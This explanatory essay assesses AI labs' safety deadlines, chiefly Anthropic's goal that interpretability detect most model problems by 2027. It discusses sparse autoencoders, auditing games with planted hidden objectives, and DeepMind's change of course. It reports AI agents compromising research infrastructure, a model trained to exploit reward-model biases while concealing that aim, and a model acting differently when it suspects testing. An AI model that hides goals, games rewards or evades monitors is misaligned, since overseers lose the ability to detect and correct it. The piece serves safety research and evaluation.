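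The company also had trouble controlling its existing agents. In July 2026 it discovered that some of them had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system until it added restrictions. In August it restricted its Astra model further because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model therefore gives safety researchers less extra time than it appears to.

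On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't say where that limit should be or who would enforce it.

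In 2023, OpenAI set a deadline for safety research to catch up with superintelligence. The new proposal would instead delay superintelligence until safeguards are ready. This is easier to defend, because nobody can promise a scientific discovery by a certain date, but it depends on competitors agreeing to the delay as well.

The target OpenAI set in 2023 is due in seven months. OpenAI has already disbanded the team, ending any special allocation of computing power to it. The wider commitment of computing power now covers safety in general rather than aligning superintelligence. Only the goal itself remains, and OpenAI did not mention it in its September 2026 account of progress towards an automated researcher.

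### What "most model problems" would mean

Anthropic's deadline is for interpretability, one of the checks that OpenAI's plan also needed. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that the company aimed to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Strictly, "by 2027" means before the year begins, which is less than a month away, though a more generous reading allows until the end of 2027.

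In the same essay he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The standard in this forecast may be higher than "most model problems", so the two dates do not contradict each other. But Amodei appears to have chosen 2027 at least as much because of need as because of the pace of interpretability research. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he wanted a way to examine it. Yudkowsky had chosen 2010 for a similar reason.

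Researchers can't simply read a network's neurons one at a time, because most of them respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. Anthropic's main tool has been the **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity x as a sum of simpler patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps nearly all the f values at zero for any given input, which tends to produce features people can recognise, such as hesitation or music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the features found would be at most about 3% of them.

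Researchers can also follow features from step to step. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" combined with "capital" activates "Austin". Anthropic traced such circuits partly by hand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

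Amodei's long-term hope was a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. He set no pass mark for the 2027 goal. A fair test would give auditors many models, each with a different planted flaw, plus some models without flaws to catch false alarms, and not tell them which is which.

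The test would also have to separate the effect of interpretability from that of auditors' other methods. Suppose auditors find 60 of 100 planted flaws by questioning the models, and 65 when they also examine the models' internals. They have detected most of the flaws, but interpretability added only five.

Meeting a goal of detecting "most" problems could still leave the most dangerous ones hidden, because the goal counts every problem equally. A scan that catches 90% of flaws would find all five flaws in a model only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), assuming the chances are independent. The flaw it is most likely to miss may be a tendency to deceive investigators.

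### Planted flaws and a real model

Amodei's evidence included an early exercise of this kind. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases of the reward models that scored it, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Questioning the model did not reveal this aim. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it.

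The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all succeeded, and some made good use of sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. This is encouraging, but the successful teams had access to both the internals and the training data, so the exercise can't show how much of the difference came from interpretability. It also involved only one flawed model, and the teams knew there was something to find.

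Later in 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave an AI agent the same problem. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that the agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time in a single investigation, and 42% of the time when the system pooled the results of many investigations. The agent could use interpretability tools, but even 42% falls short of "most", and further short of "reliably".

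AuditBench, the collection of models with hidden behaviours, covers a much wider range of flaws. Its results are a poor sign for the 2027 goal because they suggest that examining a model's internals still reveals little beyond what questioning it well can show.

Planted flaws may also be too easy to find. In October 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow topic leaves traces of that topic in its internal activity, even when the model processes unrelated text. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training might leave no such traces.

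Interpretability has produced useful evidence about at least one commercial model. For the system card, or safety report, published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic investigated the model's tendency to say that it was probably being tested. Researchers found internal features that represented artificial or suspicious situations and had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

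A company that looked only at the model's answers would have overestimated how well it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Interpretability revealed this flaw in the tests, which is valuable and hard to do any other way. However, the researchers knew where to look because the model had mentioned its suspicions, whereas Amodei's scan would have to find problems without such a clue.

### Google DeepMind's lower ambitions

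Researchers at Google DeepMind, who had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, became less hopeful about them in 2025. In a progress report that March, Lewis Smith and colleagues described using them to recognise harmful requests, including some worded differently from those in the training data. A simple probe did better, and the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Such results arise partly because the features are incomplete. OpenAI's researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, in a project that began in the superalignment team. When they replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features did not capture whatever accounted for the rest of GPT-4's ability, and they could also miss a dangerous tendency.

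Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, no longer thinks interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. It is hard to show that a network contains no deception, because researchers may have failed to find it. He still favours using interpretability alongside other methods, since a deceptive model would then have to get past several imperfect checks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and his colleagues explained that they had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They would instead choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks with a clear result.

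Amodei could accept much of this, since he also argued that partial advances in interpretability are useful even if it doesn't fully win its race with AI. His goal doesn't require a complete account of a network, and a simple probe that catches lies would count towards it. But the DeepMind results weaken his argument that a growing catalogue of features and circuits was the route to reliable detection.

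There is also a problem with how he wanted to use the scan. He compared it to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug, and scanning again to see whether the drug is working. If developers keep adjusting a model until the scan is clean, they may remove the flaw, or they may produce a version of it that the scan can't detect, as happened with written reasoning in OpenAI's experiment. Developers who use a scan this way need a second test that plays no part in the training.

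The 2027 target is not yet due, and Anthropic has not dropped any part of it. DeepMind's change of direction doesn't count against Anthropic, because the DeepMind team had made no promise about 2027. The published exercises are still well short of reliably detecting a broad set of flaws. If Anthropic misses the target, Amodei's five-to-ten-year forecast will remain open until 2035. When he made that forecast, however, he was worried that the AI he wanted to examine could arrive by 2027.
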